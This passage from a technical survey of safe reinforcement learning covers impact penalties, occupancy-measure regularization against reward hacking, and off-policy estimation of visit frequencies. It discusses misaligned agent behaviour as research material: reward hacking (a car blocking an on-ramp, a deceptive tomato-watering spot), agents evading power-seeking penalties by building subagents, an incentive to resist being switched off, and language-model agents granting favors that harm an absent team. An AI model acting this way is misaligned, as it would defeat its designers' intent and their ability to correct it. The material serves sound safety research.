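A designer who knows about the vase doesn't need an impact penalty. The state records whether the vase is whole, so the designer can make the broken-vase states the hazard set and set the limit to zero. To allow a small chance of breakage, it is better to count how often the agent goes straight while the vase is whole. This can happen at most once per run, so an undiscounted limit on it caps the probability of breakage. Counting every step with a broken vase would weight an early accident much more heavily than a late one.

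Counting the action also avoids interference. If the hazard set contains every state with a broken vase, and a cleaner sometimes knocks the vase over, the robot has a reason to obstruct the cleaner.

This approach requires a list of everything breakable and a state that records the condition of each item. A count of breakages is not enough, because the state must show which objects are still whole. With 1,000 floor cells and 20 breakable objects, there are about a billion states. The visit limit takes less computation than exact relative reachability, which has the same states but would have to compare about 10¹⁸ pairs of them.

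The labels can also come from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) has the agent estimate how reversible each action is in each state, then subtracts a larger penalty when the estimate is lower. If the estimate is only the chance of getting back to the earlier state, the penalty is again the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent that learns from experience may also learn too late. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested methods that learn to return to safety and methods that limit expected cost, including one with a multiplier. As a trap was made harder to escape, the agents using these methods all ended up in it, while agents that the experimenters reset after each run kept learning.

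Labelling by hand may be more practical for agents built on language models, whose actions include deleting files and sending messages. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts such actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those whose effects a later action can repair, and those whose effects cannot be acceptably repaired. A designer could limit how often the agent takes actions of the third kind. *Planarian* (2026) instead lets the agent's machine return to an earlier saved state, which keeps that state reachable.

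Evaluations often ignore lasting damage. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the benchmarks it reviews count an irreversible payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task. Penalizing named harms can reduce useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favors for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors reduced the harm rate in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favors granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

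### When doing nothing is dangerous

If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes within seconds. Measured against that baseline, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues raise this example themselves and suggest a better default, such as following the road, but they know of no general way to define one.

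*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that the baseline has to be a safe policy, and that designing one for continuous control is an open problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for it. This is convincing for the sushi but not for the car, which is in danger only because the agent has been driving it. The sensible default for the car is to hand control to someone competent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

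### Which effects the agent should undo

The stepwise baseline removes every reason to undo an effect, including good reasons. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default future, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a future in which the door stayed shut and the vase stayed whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

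They therefore recommend using the inaction baseline and preventing bad offsetting through the task reward. If the agent is rewarded for every step that the rescued vase stays intact, it won't put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. They add that some tasks have no clear end state, and that an agent rewarded for as long as the result lasts has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent should leave those consequences alone but may undo everything else. Both approaches require the designer to specify what the task is for.

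### Avoiding interference

The 2020 paper also defines interference precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty for side effects remains.

The method in that paper rewards the agent for being able to complete a possible future task, such as reaching a randomly chosen state. Suppose the agent would need n steps to reach that state from its current state and n′ steps from the baseline state. The reward is γ^max(n, n′), which can't exceed γ^n′, the reward for following the baseline. In a deterministic environment, no policy can therefore earn more of this reward than the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. Relative reachability with the same baseline creates the same incentives, because its loss for that state is γ^n′ minus this reward.

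Chance complicates the argument. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should allow it in those cases and protect the vase in the other 90%. Finding the right baseline would require replaying the same chance events without the agent, which the researchers don't know how to do outside a simulator.

They counted unwanted acts per run in five gridworlds. The last two contained boxes that the agent could trap while collecting coins.

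| Added reward | Sushi | Vase on the path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi. Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. The exact method avoided every side effect but ran out of memory in the largest world. In that world, the neural network still left one box trapped per run.

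### Good effects, harmless effects and chaos

An impact penalty depends on how much changes, regardless of whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalized for the total mass of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't correct this. The penalty may also discourage accidental benefits, such as discovering a cheap way to capture carbon dioxide.

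One reply is to weight the states or goals by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalizes only effects that lower the agent's estimated values. Both replies are only as good as the values they use, so they require some of the specification work that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

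In a chaotic world, any action changes many details. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty for side effects would therefore stop the agent from acting, while a weak one may fail to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, which would average out random detail, but they knew of no implementation.

The weight is as hard to choose as any per-step penalty, and Lindner and colleagues warn that when a designer lowers it in steps, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight during operation, much as a solver adjusts a multiplier, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes meets a chosen target.

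*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that these measures require fully observable states and suit only simple worlds such as gridworlds. The SafeLife results weaken the claim about simple worlds, but Turner and colleagues had not tested their method under partial observation. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that are unsure what state they are in, by measuring changes in what they expect given their beliefs. The design ranks low impact above the task but below deferring to people and keeping the off-switch available.

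### Gaining power without a penalty

Attainable utility preservation is also meant to stop a capable agent from gaining power, but the agent may find ways to do so without changing the measured quantities. In a 2020 post on his personal blog, TurnTrout, Turner considers an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues that goal. Its measured ability to stay switched on would then remain the same, however powerful it became in other ways.

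Turner proposes using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. Because an agent would seek power to get more of its own reward, this measure would be harder to evade. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty left the switch alone when the penalty's weight was above 0.125. Turner calls for more experiments to test whether the penalty allows useful but mild behavior in richer environments.

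The post also describes Stuart Armstrong's objection that the agent could build a second agent that holds it back just enough to keep its measured ability constant. The first agent then does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second does the work without restriction. Turner largely accepts the objection but replies that people had declared the approach doomed before, over problems that better design then solved. In a separate post on TurnTrout, Turner gives a 65% probability that some version of the approach will solve side effects for agents less capable than humans on a very wide range of real tasks.

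*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* traces the loophole to measuring what the agent itself could do, which the agent can change by restricting its own future choices. With an inaction baseline, the loophole lets the agent avoid penalties for gaining power but not penalties for losing options. It therefore undermines attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. A delivery robot can't use the loophole if it can't build or program other machines.

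One reply is to measure changes in the world instead of in the agent's abilities. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a penalty on changes in the expected values of many variables, compared with a world in which the agent never acted. This penalty fully counts damage done by a second agent. But it brings back the inaction baseline, which again gives the agent an incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

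## Keeping to the states a trusted policy visits

An impact penalty protects the vase because breaking it makes some states unreachable, but many harms don't do this. For example, a robot that gets in the cooks' way all morning leaves every later state reachable. A designer who can't list such harms can often name a policy that mostly avoids them, such as a human driver or the controller already in use. The designer can then require the new policy to visit the same states about as often as this trusted policy, called the reference policy.

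### Copying a policy by its visits

Imitation learning trains an agent to behave like a demonstrator. Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Ho and Ermon, instead trains the agent to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

If a copy's occupancy measure exactly matches the demonstrator's, the copy reproduces the demonstrator's policy in every state that policy visits. A near match limits every harm that depends only on the recorded state and action. For example, if the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures add up to 0.02, the copy's occupancy of any set of states is within 0.01 of the demonstrator's, even if no one has thought of that set as a hazard. Occupancy measures average over runs, so a single run can still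 look quite different.

A policy that copies a demonstrator perfectly repeats the demonstrator's mistakes and is never faster than the demonstrator. Designers who want it to do better have to add a reward, and the rest of this section is about how much to trust that reward.

### A reward that is right where the reference goes

Such a reward is usually a proxy that only approximates what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if its correlation ρ with the true reward is above 0 over the states and actions the reference policy visits, with each state-action pair weighted by its occupancy under that policy. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits.

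In a traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which goes with short commutes when people drive. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to stop a car for good on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so measuring the correlation on their driving did not reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy trained on a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

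A designer can estimate ρ by having experts score a sample of the reference policy's steps. When a network learns the proxy from such scores, its prediction error also gives a lower bound on ρ. If the average squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 0.9.

### What a gain in proxy reward guarantees

Let d be the occupancy measure of the trained policy and d₀ that of the reference. The chi-squared divergence between them is

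χ² = Σ (d(s, a) − d₀(s, a))² / d₀(s, a)

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues says that

G_true ≥ (1/ρ) [G_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²]

G_proxy is the trained policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. G_true is the same quantity for the true reward. The designer can measure G_proxy but not G_true. The last term is a deduction that depends on how far the trained policy departs from the reference and on the correlation ρ. The factor √(1 − ρ²) is 0.87 when ρ is 0.5 and still 0.44 when ρ is 0.9. The theorem requires the trained policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference also visits, since otherwise χ² is infinite.

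The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and let e be the proxy minus ρ times the true reward. Under the reference, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Under the trained policy, its mean is G_proxy − ρG_true, which also equals

Σ (d − d₀) e = Σ [√d₀ e] × [(d − d₀) / √d₀]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

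Without the constants, the designer maximizes the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The reference policy has a bound of 0, so the policy with the highest bound can't be worse than the reference, but it may be no better. For every ρ strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above 0.

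In a numerical example, the delivery robot has two dry shortcuts, a service corridor and a kitchen. The proxy rewards speed, giving 0.6 per step on the long way and 1 per step on either shortcut. The true reward is the same except that it is 0 in the kitchen, where the robot gets in the cooks' way. The robot starts on the long way with γ = 0.9, so the shortcuts can make up at most 90% of its occupancy. The reference policy uses the corridor 9% of the time and the kitchen 1%, which gives ρ = 0.69.

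| Policy | Long way | Corridor | Kitchen | Average proxy reward | √χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 8.9 | −0.73 | −0.57 |
| Corridor only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Both, in the reference's proportions | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

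The last three policies have the same proxy reward, but the divergence easily rules out the one that stays in the kitchen. However, the policy in the last row is the best under the regularized objective, and it visits the kitchen nine times as often as the reference does. When two places have the same proxy reward, the penalty favors dividing visits between them in the reference's proportions, but nothing in it marks the kitchen as harmful.

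A designer who knows about the kitchen should therefore add a visit limit for that hazard and keep the divergence to guard against unknown ones. With the kitchen capped at 1%, the best policy spends 89% of its time in the corridor, and its true reward rises by 0.32 instead of 0.24.

### Why matching actions is not enough

Chatbot developers already keep a trained model close to a trusted one, but they compare actions rather than states. The usual penalty measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the trusted policy's in each state the new policy visits. This is easy to calculate, but small differences in actions can lead to very different states.

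Suppose the robot can enter a trap that it can't leave. If its policy enters with probability 1% per step, the trap takes up about 50% of its occupancy at γ = 0.99, compared with 9% for a reference policy that enters with probability 0.1%. The usual measure of such differences is KL divergence, which sums d × log(d/d₀), where d is the policy's probability and d₀ is the reference's. The KL divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is 0.55, nearly eighty times the divergence between their actions, which is 0.007 when averaged over the run.

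Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action differences can give a guarantee like their theorem's, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or any other measure in the same broad family. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but not back. The reference policy moves with probability 1 − γ per step, and the hacking policy with twice that probability. As γ approaches 1, the difference between their actions shrinks to zero, but the share of time spent in the good state still falls from a half under the reference policy to about a third under the hacking policy.

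Something similar happens in their glucose simulation, where a policy controls a diabetes patient's insulin and the proxy reward prioritizes keeping the cost of insulin low. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes almost the same action at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Action matching works better for chatbots than in other settings because the two kinds of matching coincide there. If a run consists of one prompt and one response, the policy does not affect which states it visits. With KL, the two kinds of matching coincide even if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools.

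### Chi-squared or KL

Both divergences can compare occupancy measures, but they treat rare states very differently. The table shows the penalty for changing one state's share of visits while the other states keep the same proportions relative to each other.

| Change in the state's share | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 9.8 | 0.37 |
| From 10% to 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

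If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference does, each of its visits adds about 100 to chi-squared but only log 100, or 4.6, to KL. A policy can therefore often visit a state that the reference almost never visits and incur only a small KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained with KL, which can end up producing nonsensical text.

The last row shows a weakness of both. If the reference robot spends 10% of its time at the charger, that implies recharging is required, but the penalty for never recharging is only 0.11. Designers who want to require such visits should add a lower bound on them.

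### Estimating the ratio during training

In a small world with a known model, the designer can solve the regularized problem directly, since √χ² is a weighted straight-line distance between occupancy measures. In a large one, nobody can tabulate the occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio d/d₀ with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell two sources of data apart. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), and it repeats five steps:

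1. Collect an equal number of runs from the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy each state-action pair came from. With perfect training, its output is the logarithm of the occupancy ratio.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging (ratio − 1) over the current policy's steps.
4. At each step, subtract (λ/√χ²) × (ratio − 1) from the proxy reward.
5. Improve the policy on this adjusted reward with a standard algorithm.

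Suppose the delivery robot has learned to use only the kitchen. Its ratio there is 90 and λ is 0.087, so the penalty is 0.87 and a kitchen step earns 0.13. A step on the long way earns 0.61, and a step in the corridor, which the robot has stopped using, earns 1.01. The next round of training therefore moves the robot toward the corridor. As with the multipliers for visit limits, each state gets its own penalty, but here the ratio determines the penalty and the designer sets no bound for any state.

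Because the ratio is the exponential of the discriminator's output, a small error in the output can become a large error in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty on each step and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little.

Each round of the loop requires fresh runs of the reference policy. Estimating the ratio from old logs alone is a different and harder problem, which the next section covers.

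### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action matching with occupancy matching in four simulations and tested only action matching on a chatbot. Each entry below is the median true reward over five training runs with the best penalty weight for that method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
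|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action matching, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action matching, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy matching, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Occupancy matching, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
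| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

The glucose control results support the theory most clearly. Action matching prevented the disaster but left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did, while occupancy matching closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, action matching did nearly as well as occupancy matching. In the pandemic simulation, where the policy sets lockdown levels, occupancy matching with chi-squared divergence closed only 11% of the gap. Matching states alone with KL divergence gave the best result there, −10.24, and closed 21% of the gap.

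Except in the tomato experiment, choosing between chi-squared and KL divergence mattered much less than choosing between actions and occupancies. For the chatbot, the median scores were close, but chi-squared was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained chatbot's responses with the reference's, each of the five chatbots trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons. With KL, one of the five hacked its reward and won only 12%.

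These scores overstate how well every method would do in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty weights using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. Their theorem suggests setting λ to the proxy's standard deviation as a cautious default. This is enough for any positive correlation, because √(1 − ρ²) is never above 1. With chi-squared occupancy matching, the default scored −1.85 in traffic, −12.20 in the pandemic and 7.99 with the tomatoes, all better than the reference policy. In glucose control it scored −113.3, far below the reference's −72.6. In theory, too large a weight only pulls the policy back to the reference, so something in the training or the ratio estimates must have failed. The best weight was a fifth of the default in traffic, glucose and tomatoes, and a fiftieth in the pandemic.

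### States the discriminator misses

In theory, a state the reference never visits has an infinite ratio, so no trained policy should go there. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that policies trained with ORPO still visited such states. They attribute this to the discriminator, which gets only a few updates in each round and so underestimates the ratio in unfamiliar states. When they trained the discriminator much longer and changed nothing else, visits to unseen states fell substantially.

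More training may not be enough. The researchers prove an upper limit on the average error of the estimated ratio, but this limit shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times the data. The average also weights each state by how often the reference visits it, so it barely reflects errors in the states that matter most here, those the reference rarely or never visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the researchers observed no visits to unseen states, but warn that the discriminator may have failed to detect them.

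Liu and colleagues also replace the objective. They consider every reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Any such reward, once rescaled, is ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. An imagined adversary chooses the remainder, and its best choice has a simple formula, which leads to

G_true ≥ ρ G_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G_proxy²)

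The new bound deducts only for the part of the shift in visits that the proxy doesn't account for, and it is never lower than the earlier bound. It guarantees the corridor-only robot a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.12. For the robot that keeps the reference's proportions, it guarantees 0.24, which is exactly what that robot achieves.

In experiments on the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than ORPO and similar true reward. But they left out of the scores any runs in which the policy visited state-action pairs that the reference never visits, and reported the occupancy of those pairs separately. They had little choice, since the worst case has no lower limit on those pairs, but a good score therefore covers only the runs that kept to pairs the reference visits. The method also needs a value for ρ. They chose it by search, settling on values from 0.3 in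 traffic to 0.9 in glucose, and say there is no principled way to choose it.

A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It identifies the weights under which the trained policy would perform worst, so the designer can see where the proxy needs improvement. When the true reward included features that were missing in training, this variant lost much of its advantage, while the general method's performance barely changed.

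### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) doubt that a suitable weight λ always exists. They trained three agents in each of four gridworlds: a reference agent in a version with no way to hack, a hacking agent on the proxy reward in the full version, and an intended agent on the true reward. They then checked whether any λ would give the intended policy the highest regularized score.

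Write J for a policy's proxy return and D for its divergence from the reference. If the hacking policy is farther from the reference than the intended one, λ has to satisfy

(J_hack − J_intended) / (D_hack − D_intended) < λ < (J_intended − J_reference) / D_intended

With a smaller λ, the hack scores highest, and with a larger one, the reference policy does. If the hack is no farther from the reference policy than the intended policy is, and it earns more proxy reward, no λ makes the intended policy score highest.

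The table gives the share of ten training seeds for which some λ worked. The researchers added randomness to the policies either by making better-valued actions more likely (soft) or by taking a random action 5% of the time.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
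| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, which give a reward of 1 per step, and avoid rocks, which give −1. A switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. This hack earns so much observed reward that any penalty large enough to deter it also deters the intended improvement.

The delivery robot can run into the same problem. With its original reference, any λ below 0.113 ranks the corridor-only policy above both the kitchen-only policy and the reference. But suppose the reference uses each shortcut 1% of the time and the kitchen is slightly faster. The corridor-only and kitchen-only policies are then equally far from the reference, but the kitchen-only policy earns more proxy reward, so no λ ranks the corridor-only policy above it.

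### Why one tomato world succeeded and another failed

These results seem to contradict the tomato experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, where chi-squared matching raised the true score from 5.86 to 9.17. Both worlds have a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered. The most important difference is probably the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference on the true reward in the same world, then made it take a random action 10% of the time. A better policy only had to drop the random actions, so it could stay close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues trained their reference in a world without the deceptive spot, then froze it. This reference had learned nothing about the spot and may have crossed it as ordinary floor, which would make the hack resemble the reference's behavior.

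The layout may also matter. Laidlaw and colleagues put their deceptive spot at the end of a narrow hallway, where a few random actions would seldom take the reference policy. The ratio there is therefore high, and the hack incurs a large penalty.

The experiments also measure different things. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and didn't train with the penalty. Training could have found a fourth policy that beats the reference without being the intended one. The robot's best regularized policy is an example, since it uses both shortcuts and still gains 0.24. Laidlaw and colleagues counted any improvement over the reference as a success, which is easier to achieve than ranking the ideal policy first.

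Neither paper runs ORPO in Opryshko and colleagues' environment with their reference policy, which would be a fair test. Until someone does, the safest reading is that the method works well when the reference is nearly right and already visits the states a better policy needs. The negative results are a strong reason not to use an old policy from a different environment as the reference, though they don't show that the trained policy would have hacked. The large gaps between the soft policies and those with 5% random actions also suggest that the outcome depends on details of the reference that a designer might overlook.

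### Choosing the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues mostly took their reference policies from established practice. For traffic, they cloned a standard model of human driving, and for glucose, they cloned a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The pandemic reference policy imitated a mix of handwritten rules and real government strategies. The chatbot's reference policy was a model trained on example responses.

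Even the rare behavior of a reference policy has to be acceptable, because training can multiply visits to the states it rarely reaches. Before using a reference policy, the designer should check whether ten times as many visits to each of its least common states would be tolerable. Any state that fails this check needs its own visit limit.

Adding random actions to the reference widens the range of states a new policy can use, but it also makes the penalty for entering hazards finite. Both divergences are infinite if the new policy enters a hazard that the reference never enters. If random actions take the reference there 0.01% of the time, raising that to 1% adds only 0.98 to the chi-squared divergence, about as much as raising an ordinary state from 1% to 10%. Combining several trusted policies is a safer way to widen the range. If the designer picks one at random before each run, the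 combined occupancy measure includes only states that at least one of them visits.

The reference policy also has to run in the environment where the new policy will work. A policy that is safe in one building can visit quite different states in another, and a new policy that matches those visits will copy any mistakes the reference makes there.

### The cost to legitimate novelty

Keeping to familiar states rules out new behavior even when it would be better. Suppose the building gets a lift that would halve delivery times. The reference has never used it, so using it would make the ratio infinite, and the robot isn't allowed to try it. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can't rise if the only way to improve is through a state-action pair the reference never visits. This limitation may partly explain the pandemic results, where a policy trained on the true reward did far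 better than any that stayed near past strategies. However, they didn't measure how far that policy was from the reference.

The designer can extend the reference deliberately. If staff supervise the robot on some trips in the lift and nothing goes wrong, the designer can add those runs to the reference as 1% of its visits, which makes the penalty for using the lift finite. Supervising each new option takes people's time, but it lets them decide what counts as familiar.

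Opryshko and colleagues do without a reference policy by screening the agent's experience. When an observed reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, their method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if training on it would lower the score. The method doesn't restrict the agent to states it has already visited, so the agent can adopt a new route that the current model rates highly. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

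The method still requires the agent to start with trusted examples that contain no hacking. Without them, the method performed no better than ordinary training. In the tomato world, it worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that was unaffected by the deceptive spot. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after it learned from the trusted examples worked just as well. Much of the protection therefore came from the examples rather than the screening. The screening also doesn't block a hack if the reward model already assigns it a high value, as it might in a boat race where collecting boosts earns points.

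## Estimating visit frequencies from logged data

The methods in the previous section need fresh runs of both the new policy and the reference policy, which may not be available. For example, a hospital won't try out a new dosing policy just to see how often patients end up in danger, but it has a log in which each entry records a state, the action an earlier policy took there, and the next state. The designer may want to use this log to estimate how often a new policy would visit the hazard set (off-policy evaluation), or to train a policy to meet a visit limit without running it (offline constrained reinforcement learning).

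Suppose the current delivery robot cuts with probability 0.1 at every step, and its manufacturer offers a new version that cuts with probability 0.2. The current robot's wet-floor occupancy is 0.09, exactly at the limit, and the new robot's would be 0.18. The manager should be able to estimate the new robot's occupancy from the current robot's log.

### Why weighting whole runs fails

The most direct approach weights each logged run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it. The building responds to both robots in the same way, so the transition probabilities cancel. The weight is then the product, over all steps of the run, of

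(new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of it)

The weighted average is correct in expectation, but the weights vary enormously because each is a product of per-step ratios. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800.

For the robot, each cut doubles a run's weight and each detour multiplies it by 0.89. A typical logged run of 100 steps has ten cuts and a weight of 0.026, while a run with twenty cuts has a weight of 85. Runs with twenty or more cuts make up only 0.2% of the log, but on average they account for 54% of the total weight. The estimate from a log of a few hundred runs therefore depends mostly on whether the log includes one of these runs.

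The problem grows exponentially with the length of the run. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that if the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a run is the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. For the robot, the one-step value is only 1.11, but the value for 100 steps is about 37,600. By the usual rule of thumb, it takes that many logged runs to replace one run of the new robot.

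### Weighting single steps

The alternative weights each logged step by its occupancy ratio, w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_log(s, a), where d is the new policy's occupancy and d_log is the frequency in the log. The new policy's hazard occupancy is then the average over all logged steps, where each step counts as w if it is in the hazard set and 0 otherwise. If the log follows the old robot's occupancy measure, w is 4 for cutting from wet floor, 0.8 for going round from safe floor, and 1.8 for the other two pairs. The mean squared weight is only 1.22, regardless of run length.

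The designer can't calculate w by counting, because the log contains none of the new policy's visits. But the flow equations from the first section determine it. Multiply them by any function f(s, a) and add them up, and they become

E_log[w(s, a) (f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ) E[f(s₀, a₀)]

Here s′ is the logged next state, and a′ is an action the designer samples from the new policy in that state, using only a computer. The right-hand side requires only starting states and the new policy's first actions. The true ratio satisfies this equation for every f.

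Two choices of f are enough to calculate how often the new robot would be on wet floor without running it. First let f be 1 for cutting and 0 for going round. The new robot cuts with probability 0.2 wherever it is, so its share of cuts, c, satisfies c − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 0.2, which gives c = 0.2. Now let f be 1 on wet floor and 0 elsewhere. A cut always leads to wet floor and the robot never starts there, so d(W) − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0 and d(W) = 0.18.

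### DualDICE

In a large problem, nobody can choose the right functions by hand. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, turned the search for w into a training problem. Their derivation starts with a function x(s, a) that minimizes

½ E_log[x²] − E_new[x]

For each pair of state and action, this is ½ d_log x² − d x, which is lowest at x = d / d_log. So the minimizer is the ratio, but the second average is over the new policy's steps, which nobody has. The researchers therefore write x as a difference:

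x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

When one averages x over a discounted run of the new policy, the second term at each step cancels the first term at the next, and only the start of the run remains. The objective becomes

½ E_log[(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

which needs only the log and the starting states. At its minimum, the difference inside the square is the occupancy ratio.

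The remaining obstacle is that the square contains an average over next states, but a log usually has only one next state for each step. Squaring a single noisy value gives too large a result on average. Because ½y² is the maximum of yζ − ½ζ² over all ζ, the method trains a second network, ζ(s, a), to maximize this expression while ν minimizes the objective. Since y is no longer squared, single samples are enough, and ζ ends up equal to the ratio.

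DualDICE doesn't need to know which policies produced the log or how they chose their actions. On a small taxi problem that could be solved exactly, it was about as accurate as an earlier method based on the flow equations. On two control tasks with neural networks, it gave good, stable estimates while the earlier method did poorly. The proof of its error bound assumes the log covers every pair the new policy visits and that the ratio never exceeds some finite number.

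### Successors to DualDICE

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues describe a family of later methods. GenDICE handles long-run averages without discounting, and GradientDICE provably converges when the estimates are linear in their parameters. BestDICE showed that these methods all solve versions of the linear program over occupancy measures that solves small decision problems exactly.

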